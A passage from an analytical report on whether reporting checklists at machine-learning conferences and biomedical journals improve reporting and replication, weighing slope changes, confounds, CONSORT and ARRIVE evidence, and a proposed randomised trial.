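Code sharing may have jumped in 2019, judging by the survey's totals. Across the five conferences, the share of papers with open code rose by 56 points between 2014 and 2024. The fitted lines account for about 17 points from 2014 to 2018 (4 × 4.24) and 29 points from 2019 to 2024 (5 × 5.76). That leaves about 10 points for the year from 2018 to 2019, roughly twice the usual annual rise. The estimate is rough because a fitted line need not pass through the first and last values. Any jump in 2019 could also be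 due to the new code policies at NeurIPS and ICML.

Some items had little room to improve. The share of papers with open datasets was 68% in 2014 and rose by 3.48 percentage points a year until 2018. At that rate it would have passed 100% by 2024, so growth had to slow regardless of what the conferences did.

The periods after adoption are also short. ICML has only two years of data after adopting its form, so the slope is the difference between 2023 and 2024, and one unusual year could reverse the result. ICLR has three years, and the two conferences together account for 14 of the 35 cases.

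The p-value calculation treats the 35 cases as independent, but all seven items at a conference come from the same papers. Authors who start to document their work more carefully will probably improve on several items at once. Correcting for this wouldn't produce a significant result in favour of checklists, because fewer than half of the lines became steeper. It would further reduce the test's power to detect an effect, which was already low. If checklists made 60% of the lines steeper, even 35 independent cases would give a significant result only about 30% of the time.

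Nine of the 35 cases also involve items that the conference's form didn't mention, such as pseudocode at NeurIPS. Excluding these cases hardly changes the result. The line became steeper in 12 of the 26 cases that a form covered (46%) and in three of the other nine (33%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The survey has no proper control group of similar conferences that never introduced a form. Authors also submit to several conferences, so someone who began to report hardware because of the NeurIPS form in 2019 may have done the same at ICLR in 2020, which would raise the rate there before ICLR had any guideline. The dates are uncertain too. Coakley and colleagues date ICML's form to 2023, but Pineau and colleagues write that ICML adapted the NeurIPS checklist in 2020. If so, three of the years counted as "before" at ICML came after its first checklist.

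### Hardware and the printed checklist

A steeper line at all five conferences is weak evidence on its own, because it would happen by chance 1 time in 32 for any one item, and about 20% of the time for at least one of seven independent items. The size of the change at NeurIPS is harder to attribute to chance. A slope of 11.74 points a year adds up to almost 59 points between 2019 and 2024. At ICLR, which publishes similar research but never had a hardware question, the slope was 1.62 points a year up to 2021 and 2.17 afterwards. This contrast is probably the best evidence that a checklist has changed what machine-learning authors report.

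However, part of the rise might come from the model misreading the checklists that NeurIPS prints in its papers. As noted earlier, it once took a "[Yes]" in a checklist as proof of open code. If it often made this mistake, NeurIPS would seem to improve more than other conferences, and it does have more steeper lines than any other conference, five out of seven.

The model doesn't always make this mistake. In a NeurIPS 2024 paper, the checklist referred readers to a section for details of the computing resources. The model answered "no", with the explanation that the section contained no hardware details. In the hand-labelled sample, the model's count for hardware nearly matched the human one, so large errors on this item seem unlikely. A printed checklist answer that names a processor also gives the reader information that a bare "[Yes]" about code does not.

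For code, the possible error strengthens the survey's conclusion, because counting printed checklist answers would have made the NeurIPS line steeper after 2019, yet its slope fell slightly. The simplest way to check would be to delete the checklist pages from the NeurIPS papers and score them again. This would take little work, since NeurIPS accounts for only about a third of the papers.

### Experiments in medicine and biology

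Medical journals have used reporting checklists for much longer. CONSORT, a standard for reporting randomised trials of treatments, was first published in 1996. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not on 27 measures of complete reporting. The endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, and five of those differences were statistically significant.

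The largest significant difference in a single item was for allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of trials in other journals described it adequately, about 54% would do so in endorsing journals.

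None of the evaluations randomly assigned journals or papers to use CONSORT, and journals that endorse it may already have had better editors or authors. Three of the five people who wrote the review also led the development of CONSORT. Pineau and colleagues cite the review as evidence that CONSORT improved reporting on 22 items, but Turner and colleagues conclude only that endorsement "may benefit" reporting. A journal could endorse CONSORT just by mentioning it in its instructions, and Turner and colleagues couldn't determine which journals checked that authors complied.

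The Nature journals went further in 2013 by requiring authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist when they revised a paper. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) examined papers on animal experiments from before and after the change. The study counted a paper as complete if it covered four items: random assignment, blinding, sample size calculation, and exclusions. Authors could satisfy an item by stating that they had not taken that step.

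| Journals | Complete papers before | Complete papers after |
|---|---|---|
| Nature journals, with the checklist | 0 of 203 | 31 of 181 (17%) |
| Matched papers in other journals | 1 of 164 | 1 of 189 |

This evidence is stronger than any from the studies of machine-learning conferences, because a general trend in biology should have affected both the Nature papers and the matched papers. The Nature journals may still have changed in other ways at the same time.

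Automated scoring of methods sections gives similar results. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* found that the average score for *Nature* rose by nearly two points within a few years of its push for better reporting. *PNAS* published several reports calling for more rigour, but its average score rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. Reporting did not clearly improve on every item, however. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell* and found no significant change in how often papers in either journal reported the sex of the animals.

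The strongest design for testing a checklist is a randomised trial. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested the checklist for ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for reporting animal research. The trial randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* into two groups. For one group, the journal asked authors to complete the checklist and give the page where the manuscript covered each item. It handled the other group as usual. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

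The journal accepted 672 of the papers (the abstract misprints this as 762). After others had removed any checklist from the files, two trained people scored each paper without knowing its group. No paper in either group met all 38 requirements. Compliance improved significantly on only one requirement. The share of papers that described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, rose from 52.1% to 74.1%.

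Hair and colleagues conclude that asking for a checklist without checking it has little or no effect. "Little" seems more accurate than "no". The checklist group did better on 29 of the 38 requirements, worse on six and the same on three. The average gain was about 2.5 percentage points, or about one extra requirement per paper. The requirements aren't independent, but a lead on so many would be surprising if the checklist did nothing. The trial was designed to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single requirement, so it would have missed most smaller gains.

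Some of those gains were on important items. The share of papers that stated whether animals had been assigned at random was 29.1% without the checklist and 41.5% with it, though Hair and colleagues didn't plan this comparison in advance. Reporting of blinding hardly changed, at 18.8% without the checklist and 19.2% with it. The median time that papers spent in the editorial office rose from six days to nine with the checklist.

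The contrast between *PLOS ONE* and the Nature journals suggests that checklists work better when journals enforce them, but it can't establish this because the two studies used different forms, items and designs. The Nature journals also asked for the checklist at revision, when authors had more reason to comply because they were close to publication. Most machine-learning conferences are more like *PLOS ONE*, since authors complete the form at submission and nobody systematically checks it against the paper. The trial's small average gain is therefore probably a better guide than the Nature result to what those forms achieve.

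### Effects on replication

No study appears to have tested whether papers written with a checklist replicate more often than those written without one. Coakley and colleagues' estimate that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64% doesn't answer this question, because they calculated it from the sharing of code and data.

Momeni and colleagues come closest to testing whether checklists improve reproducibility. Participants succeeded more often with documentation improved according to a checklist's guidelines, but the difference could be due to chance. Errors caused by the repository didn't fall significantly until participants also had a ready-made environment. The clearest benefit was that 63% of participants with the improved documentation could compare their output with a reference, up from 22%. But specialists had rewritten this documentation and made sure the code ran, which is far more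 than authors do when they fill in a checklist. The study also tested only whether the methods ran, not whether they reproduced the published results.

Better reporting should help a second team reproduce a paper if it covers the right details. The evidence that checklists improve reporting is strongest for hardware, but Raff found no significant relationship between whether a paper stated its hardware and whether he could reproduce it. Data splits looked more important in the 2024 replication study, though that evidence was weak. After the conferences introduced checklists, the share of papers describing their splits rose faster at NeurIPS but fell at the other four conferences, by between 0.6 and 3.3 points a year. A conference could therefore get more papers to report such details without making them much easier to replicate.

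A randomised trial could measure the effect on replication directly. A conference would give the checklist to a random half of its authors, and people or agents who didn't know which half a paper came from would try to replicate the results. If the checklist raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, the number of papers needed in each group for 80% power at the 5% level would be

n = 2.80² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

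Agents have made a trial of this size feasible, since participants in the ICML 2026 challenge examined almost three times as many papers. Finding a suitable control group is harder, because most authors already know the existing checklists and would write with those questions in mind even if they weren't given one. A conference could avoid this problem by asking a randomly chosen group of authors a new question, such as one that asks them to identify their test examples.
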